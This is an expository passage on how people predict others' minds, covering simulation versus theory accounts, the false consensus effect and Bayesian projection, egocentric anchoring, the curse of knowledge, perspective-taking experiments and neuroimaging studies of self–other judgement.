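Stich and Nichols saw that mistakes might reveal which method people use. False beliefs about how people reason should affect the accuracy of my predictions if I use a theory, but not if I predict your reasoning by running my own. Philosophers describe this as the question of whether mindreading is "cognitively penetrable", meaning that what the predictor believes about minds can influence it.

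One example Stich and Nichols gave in 1992 was an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975), who sold one-dollar lottery tickets. She let some buyers choose their ticket and handed the others one. When she later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Stich and Nichols argued that people who hear about the experiment don't expect this difference. If these people were simulating the buyers, they should feel the same attachment to a chosen ticket and predict the higher price.

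Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues (1995) repeatedly failed to reproduce Langer's effect. If choosing a ticket doesn't reliably make people value it more, then people who expect no difference haven't made a mistake.

Saxe made a broader case, which she called the argument from error. She started with an example from physics. When people draw the path of an inner tube as it leaves a spiral waterslide, many continue the curve, although the tube flies off straight. Almost nobody draws it curving the other way. Someone who used a scale model of the slide might make errors too, but Saxe thinks they would scatter evenly around the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction suggest that people are relying on a false theory.

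Errors that always go in the same direction don't rule out simulation. A scale model with a rougher surface than the real slide would be wrong in the same direction every time. Similarly, someone whose mind differed from other people's in some constant way would make one-sided errors by simulating them. So Saxe needs mistakes that simulation wouldn't produce and that match a false belief about minds, and she has at least one good candidate.

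In an experiment by Ted Ruffman (1996), a child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watched someone move a hidden bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought the bead was, children overwhelmingly said red. None said yellow, so they weren't simply guessing. If they had simulated the adult successfully, they would have found that the adult didn't know, and if they had failed to set aside their own knowledge, they would have said green. Saxe explains the result by proposing that four-year-olds believe people who don't know something get it wrong.

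Her best example with adults comes from Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999), who asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People took about equal credit for good and bad events, but they expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias. If the spouses had used their own minds as the model, they should have predicted answers as even-handed as their own.

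### Wrong inputs

Simulation theorists usually reply that such errors come from feeding the wrong inputs into the simulation. Many people are surprised that so many participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments kept giving what they thought were painful shocks because an experimenter told them to. Saxe takes this surprise as a sign that we hold too rosy a theory of other people. But someone who only reads about the experiment has not faced the experimenter, and she may leave out of her simulation the pressure that made people obey.

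Predictors may also fail to keep their own mental states out of the simulation. Adults and children tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, an error called the curse of knowledge. Simulation theorists treat such egocentric errors as evidence for their view, since a person who uses her own mind as the model would be expected to leave some of her own beliefs in it. Saxe accepts this explanation of the curse of knowledge but denies that it accounts for the children's answers about the beads, because a child influenced by her own knowledge would have said green. She argues that simulation theorists must explain why the inputs were wrong in this particular way, not merely say that they were wrong.

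*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds to this challenge with new explanations of several of the examples, including why adults sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how rational other people are. Even if these explanations are right, the wrong-inputs reply has the same weakness as a very broad theory-theory. For almost any mistake, one can think of an input that would have produced it. In the marriage study, for instance, a wife might have imagined her husband wanting to look good. But she would have got this input from a belief about husbands, or about people, and that belief is a piece of theory.

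### Combining the two

Nichols and Stich later gave up part of their argument. By 2003, they had noticed that people predict some things well, such as what conclusions others will draw from evidence, and other things badly, such as biased decisions. They proposed that simulation produces the accurate predictions and something else produces the inaccurate ones. Saxe disagreed, because people keep a rough theory when its shortcuts usually give the right answer, so a theory can produce accurate predictions too. A prediction's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the person simulated. Lisa, for example, was simulating when she got the gambler wrong.

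Many theorists now believe that neither account is enough by itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about which matters more. Nichols and Stich, and Carruthers in his work with George Botterill, treat theory as central and simulation as a supplement. Goldman, Heal, and Currie and Ravenscroft do the reverse. Stich and Nichols's reply to Heal, *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, has a section titled "Why It's Not Useful to Ask 'Who Wins?'"

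Saxe describes two ways of combining theory and simulation. People might use theory in some situations and simulation in others, or they might use both together for the same prediction, which is the view she prefers. On that view, the predictor uses theory to decide which beliefs and desires to imagine, how far to depart from her own, and when her own reasoning is a poor guide to the other person's. Lisa, for example, uses her knowledge that Frank is shy to decide what to imagine outside the crowded café. This would explain the errors with the beads and the marriages, since a false theory can distort a simulation before it starts. It also means that Lisa needs a theory of people as well as a mind like Frank's, so simulation saves her less effort than Gordon originally hoped.

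## Treating one's own choice as evidence about others

Lisa had no reason to think Frank's wishes differed from her own, so she expected him to turn down the coin toss, as she would have. Psychologists call this social projection, which means expecting others to think, feel or choose as one does.

People project onto others even behavior they might be ashamed of. In 1931 Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport found that the more cheating students admitted to, the more of their fellow students they believed had cheated. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports more than a hundred later studies with similar results. For decades most researchers considered this projection irrational. If they were right, simulation has a built-in bias that shows up whenever the predictor knows little about the other person.

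### The sandwich-board study

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for thirty minutes wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students had volunteered for what they thought was a study of communication, and the experimenter told them they would get course credit even if they refused. Each student privately ticked a box to agree or refuse, then estimated what percentage of students would agree. Another 104 students only read about the request and said what they would do.

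| Situation and sign | Students who agreed | Estimated share agreeing, by those who agreed | Estimated share agreeing, by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, "Eat at Joe's" | 28 of 40 | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Real, "Repent" | 20 of 40 | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Imagined, "Eat at Joe's" | 27 of 51 | 64.6% | 31.2% |
| Imagined, "Repent" | 27 of 53 | 58.3% | 29.7% |

In all four cases, each side thought that most students would choose as they had. Ross and colleagues named this the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice think it more common than people who reject it do. The effect is a difference between the two groups' estimates, whether or not either estimate is accurate. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but he probably thinks it less odd than the rest of us do. People can even show the effect while underestimating how common their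 choice is. Of the students who faced the real "Eat at Joe's" request, 70 percent agreed, but those who agreed estimated only 61 percent.

The students' choices also affected how they judged individuals. Each student rated the character of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, as if only an unusual person would do that. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

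The effect also appeared in another of the studies, in which 80 students sorted themselves into categories and estimated how many college students fell into each. Those who preferred brown bread thought that 52.5 percent of students preferred it, while those who preferred white bread thought that 37.4 percent preferred brown. On 32 of 34 items, students in a category gave a higher estimate for it than other students did, but the difference was often small, and it was negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

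These were all students at one university in the 1970s, but the false consensus effect has held up well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 well-known findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries, testing each finding in about half of the samples. The false consensus effect was one of only 15 findings that produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

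### A sample of one

Half of the students refused to wear the "Repent" sign, so both sides' estimates were far off. But people can reason well and still get a wrong answer if they have little evidence. Suppose a woman enjoys Ingmar Bergman's films, her fiancé doesn't, and she thinks the films are more popular than he does. Krueger and Clement explain that both may be reasoning correctly, because each has seen only one response to Bergman, their own.

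The psychologist Robyn Dawes worked this out in 1989 using Bayes' rule, and applied it to the Stanford data. Picture an urn containing 100 chips, some red and some blue. Every mixture is equally likely, from no blue chips to 100, so each of the 101 mixtures has a probability of about 0.0099. The chance of drawing a blue chip is one half. Now you draw one chip, and it is blue. An urn with no blue chips is no longer possible, and urns with many blue chips are more likely than before, because they yield blue chips more often. The probability that the urn holds 80 blue chips becomes

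0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.0158

If you do the same for every mixture and then average the share of blue chips, weighting each mixture by its new probability, you get 0.67. For a large population there is a shortcut. If *k* of the *n* chips you have drawn are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A student who knows nothing else about her fellow students can treat her own choice as a random sample of one. If she agreed to wear the sign, she should estimate that (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 2/3, of students would agree. If she refused, she should estimate (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3. Two students who chose differently would therefore give estimates 33 points apart without either making a mistake.

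Averaged over the two signs, the Stanford students who agreed to the real request estimated that 62 percent of students would agree, and those who refused estimated 33 percent. These estimates are close to statistically ideal, but only if the students knew nothing else about their peers. The formula gives the same answer as adding two imaginary people to the sample, one who agreed and one who refused. That represents very little prior knowledge. Someone who lives among other students surely has more, so her own choice should affect her estimate less.

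A student's own choice should quickly lose influence on her estimate as she learns what others chose. Suppose each student also learns the choices of ten others, five of whom agreed and five of whom refused. The student who agreed now has six agreements out of eleven, so her estimate is (6 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 7/13, or about 54 percent. The student who refused has five out of eleven, so her estimate is 6/13, or about 46 percent. The gap between their estimates has fallen from 33 percentage points to 8.

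The argument also applies to the sender in the trust game. Suppose she would return half the money herself, and receivers either return half or keep everything. With no other evidence, she should put the chance of getting 15 dollars back at 2/3, so she can expect 10 dollars on average, the same amount she handed over. Her own honesty is some evidence about the receiver, but in this case not enough for her to expect a profit.

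Treating one's own choice as evidence about another person's assumes that both people come from the same population, like chips drawn from one urn. A blue chip from one urn may not be evidence about the chips in another, so a person's own answer may be poor evidence about a language model's.

### Does projecting make people more accurate?

Dawes showed that projection can be reasonable, but did not show that it helps in practice. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested this by asking people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer, or their own spouse. He calculated how much weight each person should have given their own attitudes to predict as accurately as possible. People projected a good deal, but 65 percent would have predicted more accurately by projecting more.

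Hoch found that 63 percent of people predicting consumers projected their own views too much, compared with 16 percent of those predicting peers and 24 percent of those predicting their spouse. People also had trouble picking out other useful information and using it consistently. So even someone who overestimated how many people agreed with her could often have predicted more accurately by relying more on her own view.

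Projection helps because most people hold the majority view on most questions. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with four film actors. Suppose 70 percent of filmgoers like actor A, 70 percent like B, 30 percent like C and 30 percent like D, and that each person's opinions of the four are unrelated. Then 65 percent of filmgoers agree with the majority about at least three of the actors, and only 8 percent agree with it about one or none. A filmgoer will usually be in the minority about at least one actor, but if she can't tell which, her best strategy is to assume she is always in the majority.

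### Giving one's own choice too much weight

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is reasonable and tried to measure how much was not. They asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and then had them estimate what percentage of people would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed.

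That alone doesn't show that they reasoned badly. But if people give their own answers the right weight, their errors shouldn't depend on what they answered, and the students' errors did. Compared with the true figures, they gave higher estimates for statements they agreed with than for statements they rejected. The correlation between agreeing and overestimating was a modest 0.16. Krueger and Clement called this the "truly false consensus effect". They warned some students about the bias beforehand, showed others the correct figure after every estimate, and did both with a third group, but none of this reliably reduced the effect.

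The students' estimates were barely accurate, with a correlation of 0.07 with the true figures. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01. Although projection had misled the students, it also accounted for nearly all of their accuracy. They couldn't tell how far to trust it, since students with unusual opinions projected as much as students with typical ones.

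In this experiment, undergraduates were predicting American adults in general. Hoch's results suggest that people project too much onto such a broad group, but do so less often with their peers. So the bias might only show that the students hadn't allowed for how different they were from other adults.

A second experiment is harder to explain away. Each of 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated what percentage of people would agree. They then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, and estimated again. When the two answers differed, every student knew of one person who agreed and one who disagreed, so their estimates should have been the same. But students who had agreed themselves estimated 59 percent on average, and those who had disagreed estimated 47 percent. Overall, a student's own answer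 moved the estimate by 21 points, and the other student's answer moved it by fewer than 10.

The students recognised the bias in other people. When Krueger and Clement asked them what the other student would estimate, they expected someone who agreed to give a figure about 17 points higher than someone who disagreed. But they didn't discount their own estimates in the same way. In their defence, a student knows whether her own answer was sincere, and may have wondered whether a stranger's was.

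In the last experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many of the Stanford students had agreed. Then they imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty, and gave a new estimate each time. Students who would have worn the sign initially gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After twenty imagined participants who had agreed, the gap was still 15 points, with estimates of 67 and 52 percent. The formula gives 96 and 91 percent (22/23 and 21/23).

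No amount of prior knowledge can explain why one choice made a difference of 20 points at first and 15 at the end. If the students had firm views about how undergraduates behave, twenty encounters might not have changed those views much, but their own choice shouldn't have either. Suppose their prior knowledge was worth four imaginary people instead of two. Their own choice should then make a difference of 1/5, or 20 points, which is what Krueger and Clement found at the start. After twenty more people, the difference should be 1/25, or 4 points.

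Another 97 students did the chip problem, which doesn't involve people. When they imagined drawing one blue chip, three quarters of them left their estimate at 50 percent instead of raising it to 67, whereas the other students had treated their own single choice as highly informative. So it is unlikely that people project because they have grasped Dawes's argument, though their estimates may be about right when they have no other information.

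### Where projection comes from

Ross and colleagues suggested several reasons why people expect others to choose as they do. People mix mostly with others like themselves, so the choices they see are a biased sample. Their own choice also comes to mind more easily than the alternative, and it can be comforting to think that others would do the same. The reason most relevant to simulation is that people have to fill in details that a description leaves out. In one of the study's stories, a man in a business suit asks a shopper whether she likes the supermarket she is leaving. She says she does, and he asks her to sign a release letting the store use the film of her answer in a television commercial. Readers have to imagine the man, the setting and much else. A reader who pictures him as charming will expect to sign the release and will expect other people to sign it too.

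*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this idea. The false consensus effect was larger for questions that people could interpret in more than one way. On this account, as in the wrong-inputs reply to Saxe, the simulation fails because of the predictor's inputs, although here she may not know that she has filled in any details.

The influence may also run the other way, with people choosing what they think most others choose. Krueger and Clement found some evidence against this. Students who learned that twenty others had agreed to wear the sign were not significantly more likely to say they would wear it, although the figures, 43 percent against 31, leave room for doubt. Krueger and Clement also cite a 1985 study in which kidney patients whose transplants had succeeded gave higher estimates of the success rate than those whose transplants had failed. Conformity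 can't explain that difference, because patients don't choose whether their transplants succeed.

People can treat their own choices as evidence about others without imagining being anyone else. Krueger and Clement suspect that people link themselves with the norm automatically, so that "most people are like me" comes to mind without any reasoning. Simulation would produce the false consensus effect, but this simpler habit would too, so the effect can't show that people simulate.

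### When people stop projecting

If one's own choice is a sample from one's own group, it should count for less when predicting members of other groups, and people do seem to treat it that way. In a meta-analysis, *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, Robbins and Krueger (2005) found that people project more onto groups they belong to than onto groups they don't. Projection onto other groups was small but positive.

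Less expectedly, people projected more onto their own group when experimenters had created it in the laboratory than when it was a real social category. Perhaps this is because people have no stereotypes about a newly created group, so they can base their predictions only on themselves.

In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project onto others who seem similar to them and rely on stereotypes, or general beliefs about a group, for those who seem different. In terms of the older debate, projecting relies on one's own mind, while a stereotype is a piece of theory. A series of experiments by Ames supported the proposal. *Mind-reading in strategic interaction* extends it to negotiations and social dilemmas, in which people act on their guesses about the other side.

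But Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, ran four replications of Ames's studies, and the results of all four contradicted his. Participants projected onto the other person whether or not that person seemed similar to them. This is a serious problem for the idea of a switch, but not for the findings about groups, since a person can belong to another group and still seem similar.

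The results of the largest recent test fall somewhere in between. Sened, Phan and Thornton (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies*, had 1,136 people in four studies infer the beliefs and preferences of celebrities, invented characters and people they knew. Participants drew more on themselves when the other person seemed similar, as Ames had predicted, and more on stereotypes when the person seemed dissimilar. They did more of both when they liked the person. When they knew the person well, they used what they knew about that person in particular.

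Since liking went with both projection and stereotyping, people evidently use the two together. The results show an association, and the cause could run in either direction. For example, if I assume that a celebrity shares my taste in music, I will probably rate her as similar to me.

How much people project also depends on what they have in mind when they start. Ames, Mor and Toma put people in a frame of mind to look for either differences or similarities. Looking for differences made people project less if they were thinking about themselves, but more if they were thinking about the other person's group. They seem to have moved their estimate away from whatever they started with. Advice to remember that people differ could therefore either weaken projection or strengthen it.

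Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, in *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, found that people on average believe others to be more prejudiced than themselves. The difference was medium to large (0.71 standard deviations), but it varied enormously between studies. This tendency can occur together with projection. The false consensus effect requires only that prejudiced people expect more prejudice in others than unprejudiced people do, and both groups may still think they are less prejudiced than average.

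## How people adjust for differences, and how far they fall short

To predict what Frank will do, Lisa starts with what she would do and then adjusts for his being shyer than she is. Psychologists have found that people often adjust too little.

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a general habit they called anchoring and adjustment. People start from a convenient value, the anchor, and move away from it until they reach an answer they can accept. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people use this same process to judge what others see or think, with their own view as the anchor. A person jumps some distance from her own view, checks whether the result seems plausible, and jumps again if it doesn't.

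Suppose a woman has just tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and the difference seemed obvious to her. If you ask her what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told, she might start near 100, decide that is clearly too high, and try 80 and then 65. If she finds anything between 40 and 65 plausible, she will stop at 65, the edge of that range nearest her starting point. Someone with the same range who started from zero would stop at 40.

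Some earlier findings fit this account. In one experiment, people followed another person's instructions to move objects around a set of boxes, some of which the other person couldn't see into. They often looked at an object that the other person couldn't see before looking at the right one. In another experiment, students put on an embarrassing T-shirt with a singer's picture and guessed how many people in the room could identify him. They tended to guess too high, but 73 percent said they had first considered another number, usually a higher one.

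### Hurried guesses and rewarded guesses

Epley and colleagues tested the idea with stories about a man called Tom. In one, Tom sees a comedian on a friend's recommendation and either loves or hates the show. He then leaves someone a message saying that you have to see this comedian to believe how hilarious he is. His voice is flat, so the message could be sincere or sarcastic. The students knew whether Tom had liked the show, and had to say how the listener, who didn't know, would interpret the message.

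What the students knew about Tom's evening affected their answers, especially when they had to hurry. It should have made no difference, since the listener hears the same message either way. Of the students who had only three seconds, 66 percent expected the listener to hear sarcasm if they knew Tom had hated the show, and 28 percent if they knew he had loved it. When the experimenters asked students to take their time, the figures were 50 and 45 percent, a difference too small to be reliable.

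A reward for accuracy had a similar effect. In Vancouver, 61 students tasted the two colas, knowing which was which, and estimated what percentage of people could identify them without being told. The average estimate was 65 percent, but it was 54 percent among students who could win a $50 voucher for the most accurate estimate. In a pilot test, people who didn't know which cola was which got it right half the time, as they would by guessing.

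The students took more account of other people's lack of information when they had extra time or were offered money, so they evidently knew that others lacked it. This suggests that people stop adjusting too early. Hurried students also took longer to answer that the listener would disagree with them (1.01 seconds) than that he would agree (0.82 seconds). This is weaker evidence, because going against one's own impression might be slow even if nobody adjusts in steps.

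The last experiment tested where people stop adjusting. Some students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous email from Tom as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. Among students who knew Tom was being sarcastic, the average estimate was 61 percent and the plausible range ran from 59 to 73. Among those who knew he was sincere, the estimate was 78 and the range ran from 64 to 78. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the students knew, as the theory predicts. If they had weighed their own view against the reader's ignorance, their estimates should have fallen near the middle.

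Results under time pressure complicate this account. Hurried students who knew Tom was sarcastic estimated 44 percent, well below the 59 percent that other hurried students gave as the lowest plausible figure. People who adjust only until they reach a plausible value shouldn't stop below the plausible range. Epley and colleagues suggest that people who start from their own view consider extreme values that never occur to people who are asked for a range. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

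The two steps also match the two theories of mindreading. Anchoring on one's own view resembles simulation, and Epley and colleagues think people's theories about how minds differ guide the adjustment. They don't expect people to always predict others this way. Someone may instead remember what a close friend thinks, and a logger predicting an environmentalist may not start from his own opinions. People on opposite sides of a dispute tend to overestimate how much they differ. All of this evidence comes from people's answers and how fast they give them, but researchers have also looked for signs of adjustment in brain scans.

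### Knowledge that people can't set aside

Students had trouble ignoring what they knew about Tom even though they knew the listener didn't share it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied the same problem with money at stake. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and paid them for accurate predictions of each company's 1980 earnings. Other students then received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and earned a dollar each time they came within 10 percent of the first group's average prediction. To do this well, they had to ignore the actual earnings, which the first group hadn't seen. Camerer and colleagues described their guesses with a simple formula:

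guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's prediction)

*w* is 0 if the student ignores what she knows and 1 if she guesses as though everybody knew it. Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $2.00 a share and the true figure was $3.00. A student who guesses that they predicted $2.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

When students who had seen the companies' actual earnings guessed the first group's predictions, their guesses generally leaned towards those earnings. Knowing the earnings seems to have caused this, because students who guessed without seeing them showed no such lean. Some students learned the correct answer after each company, but they did no better than the rest.

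One report shows how knowing the outcome could have affected students' guesses about the first group. It mentioned that buying another firm had cut a company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. The company's earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. A student who knows this may give the remark about the 30 cents a lot of weight and assume that the first group did too. It is easy to work out that people who don't know which cola is which might be guessing, but much harder to read a report as if one didn't know what happened next. This may be why a reward helped with the colas but payment didn't remove the bias here. Camerer and colleagues concluded that incentives don't reduce the bias, but they paid every student, so they showed only that the bias persists when people are paid.

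Trading reduced the curse of knowledge in two groups of nine students, who bought and sold certificates that paid out an earlier group's average prediction. Their bias was about half that of students who guessed alone. The less biased traders were slightly more active, which probably helped move prices in the right direction. The curse can even benefit the person who knows less. For example, someone selling a car with a hidden fault may lower the price because they feel the buyer must partly suspect it.

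Psychologists disagree about how large the curse of knowledge is. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom gave adults a harder version of the Sally and Anne test. In the story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. Some adults knew the violin was in the red container, and others knew only that it had been moved. The first group thought Vicki was more likely to look in the red container than the second group did. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the test on a larger scale in 2014 and found a much smaller effect.

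### States that people aren't in

A predictor may also lack a feeling that the other person has, such as thirst, fear or attachment to a possession. She then has to imagine it, and may imagine it too weakly. Van Boven and his colleagues divide such predictions into two judgements. People first estimate how they would react in the other person's situation, and then adjust for how the other person differs from them. Even if they adjust correctly, the prediction can be wrong because they misjudged their own reaction.

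In an experiment reported in 2003, Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym, either before or after exercise, to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Both groups imagined the same situation, so those who had exercised seem to have let their own thirst influence their predictions.

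Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, found a similar gap between buyers and sellers. Owning a thing makes people value it more, which is called the endowment effect. Non-owners fail to appreciate this effect and have difficulty learning about it, and their failure to appreciate it leads them to make poor choices when they deal with owners.

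These gaps can damage trust. Suppose a woman offers her neighbour 50 dollars for an old bicycle and he refuses to sell for less than 90. She has tried to see it from his side, and 90 still looks unreasonable, so she decides he is greedy. Epley and colleagues expect this to happen often, because people who believe they have already allowed for someone's situation will blame any remaining difference on that person's character.

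### Whether trying harder helps

The usual advice for avoiding such mistakes is to put yourself in the other person's shoes. In the experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), one group was told to take the other person's perspective and a control group wasn't. When the researchers described the experiments to 336 people online, about two thirds expected participants who took the other person's perspective to judge others more accurately.

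Fifteen of the 25 experiments used standard tests with strangers. Participants identified emotions from photographs of faces, postures or eyes, told real smiles from fake ones, or spotted lies on video. Those told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and generally took longer, but on average they were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate. In nine more experiments, people predicted what a partner or a stranger they had just met thought of things like films, jokes and hobbies. The instruction didn't help there either. Across all 25 experiments, the average effect on accuracy was small and negative (−0.23 standard deviations).

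The task already required the control groups to work out what other people thought or felt. So the results show only that a deliberate extra attempt to take another's perspective added nothing on average, not that perspective-taking is useless. The instruction did make people less egocentric in the test with Vicki's violin, though the difference was clear only when Eyal and colleagues pooled four experiments.

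Becoming less egocentric doesn't always make a predictor more accurate. In the violin test, participants knew something that Vicki didn't, so moving away from their own view was bound to bring them closer to hers. The same was true of Tom's messages and the colas. But a spouse's opinions may be close to one's own, and Hoch had found that many people would have predicted their spouses better by projecting more. Extra effort helps a predictor use what she already knows about how the other person differs from her, but it doesn't supply facts she lacks, such as whether a stranger likes bowling.

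New information does help. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people guessed how someone else felt about a series of pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face. The guessers who saw the pictures had the same input as the person they were predicting, so simulation theory can explain the result.

### Asking instead

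The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either half or all of the statements.

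| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Wrote about a day as their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Writing about the partner's day did not help people predict more answers correctly, and it significantly increased the average distance between prediction and answer. Asking helped, but only with the statements that the couple had discussed. This is unsurprising, since people had already heard their partner's answers to those statements, although they heard them in words and still had to turn them into numbers. They did not notice how much asking helped. Those who had asked about everything got nearly twice as many right as the control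 group, but their confidence ratings were about the same.

*Through a looking glass darkly*, a 2019 review by Epley and Eyal, also concludes that asking the other person is the most widely effective method, and that people using an effective method seem largely unable to tell that it works. Both authors worked on the 25 experiments, so the review is not an independent check.

Asking works only if the other person knows the answer and is willing to give it honestly. The couples Eyal and colleagues studied had no obvious reason to lie about London or Paris. But a chess player can't ask her opponent for his next move, and in the trust game a receiver who plans to keep all 30 dollars can promise to return half.

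Imagining the other side's view may make matters worse in such cases. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, report that considering other group members' perspectives makes people's judgements of what is fair less self-centred. But in competitive settings it can lead people to expect selfishness from others, and they may then act more selfishly themselves. A sender who tries hard to think like the receiver might therefore keep her 10 dollars because she wrongly expects the receiver to be selfish.

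## Brain activity when judging similar and dissimilar people

Ames proposed that people predict those like themselves by simulation and everyone else by some other method. Behavioural experiments have given conflicting results, so researchers have also looked for a difference in brain scans, since the two methods might involve different parts of the brain. Most of this work concerns the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead on the inner surfaces of the brain's two halves. Anatomists call its lower part ventral and its upper part dorsal.

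By 2006, researchers had linked the dorsal part of the medial prefrontal cortex to mindreading, and the ventral part mainly to tasks in which people describe themselves, such as reporting their preferences or mood. Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006), in *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, combined these findings with the idea that simulation requires relevant similarity. If people simulate only those who seem relevantly similar to them, they should consult their own preferences mainly when judging such people, and the ventral part should then be more active.

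### A liberal and a conservative

Mitchell and colleagues showed 15 students in the Boston area photographs and descriptions of two strangers. One was a liberal with the usual pastimes of a student at a liberal arts college in the Northeast. The other was a fundamentalist Christian who went to religious and Republican events at a university in the Midwest. The students believed both people were real, but the researchers had made them up.

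The students then lay in a brain scanner and judged how likely each stranger was to agree with 66 questions, such as whether they would enjoy having a roommate from a different country. They also answered the questions for themselves.

Afterwards, a reaction-time test measured which stranger each student identified with. The students sorted photographs and pronouns by pressing one of two keys. In one block of trials, the liberal's photograph shared a key with words like "me" and "mine", and in another the conservative's did. Someone who identifies with the liberal should be faster in the first block, and most students were. The researchers then treated the liberal as the similar person for the eight students who identified with the liberal most, and the conservative as the similar person for the other seven.

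The table gives the percentage change in the scanner's signal in three of the areas that responded differently to the two strangers.

| Area | Similar person | Dissimilar person |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral medial prefrontal cortex | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Right occipital cortex (strongest point) | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The ventral part responded more to the similar person and the dorsal part more to the dissimilar one. The photographs can't explain this, since the person who counted as similar for one group counted as dissimilar for the other. The ventral part was about equally active when students answered for themselves and when they gave a stranger the same answer as their own, but less active when they gave the stranger a different answer.

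Mitchell and colleagues took this as support for simulation, but only of similar people. The students seemed to consult their own likes and dislikes when judging someone like them, but not when judging someone unlike them. The researchers suggested that people may fall back on stereotypes to judge those unlike them, and that this may be one source of prejudice. They also limited their claim to feelings, preferences and attitudes. People may work out what others know or believe in another way, as the children did in Ruffman's experiment with the beads.

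The evidence for even this limited claim is weak. The seven students in the second group barely identified with the conservative. On average they were only 13 milliseconds faster when the conservative shared a key with "me", while the other eight were 120 milliseconds faster when the liberal did. Only three of the 15 students placed themselves on the conservative side of a political scale, so for at least four of the seven, the "similar" person was a conservative whose politics they didn't share.

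The occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, mainly processes what people see. It also responded more to the similar person, by a wider margin than the ventral part did, but this is not a reason to think it was simulating anyone. Perhaps the students paid more attention to a person they identified with. The strangers were invented, so there were no right answers about their opinions, and the experiment couldn't show whether students predicted better by consulting their own opinions.

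### Looking for the same neurons

These scans have the same limit as Wicker's scans of disgust. They can't show whether judging oneself and judging a similar person use the same cells. Jenkins, Macrae and Mitchell (2008), in *Repetition suppression of ventromedial prefrontal activity during judgments of self and others*, tried to get around this by using the fact that neurons respond less when they process the same thing twice in a row. If a region responds less to a second task because of the first, the two tasks probably share some neurons, and if its response doesn't drop, they probably don't.

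Participants judged themselves immediately after a judgement about themselves, a similar person or a dissimilar person. The ventral response was weaker when the earlier judgement was about themselves or the similar person, but not when it was about the dissimilar person. This is better evidence of overlap than finding that both kinds of judgement produce activity in the same place. It still doesn't show what the shared neurons do, since they might respond to how important a person is to the participant, or how much the participant likes that person.

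*Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing* reports that, in recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain, judging oneself and judging others involved many of the same areas. But *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* reports that judging someone else's uncertainty about a decision involved an area next to, but separate from, the one that tracked people's uncertainty about their own decisions.

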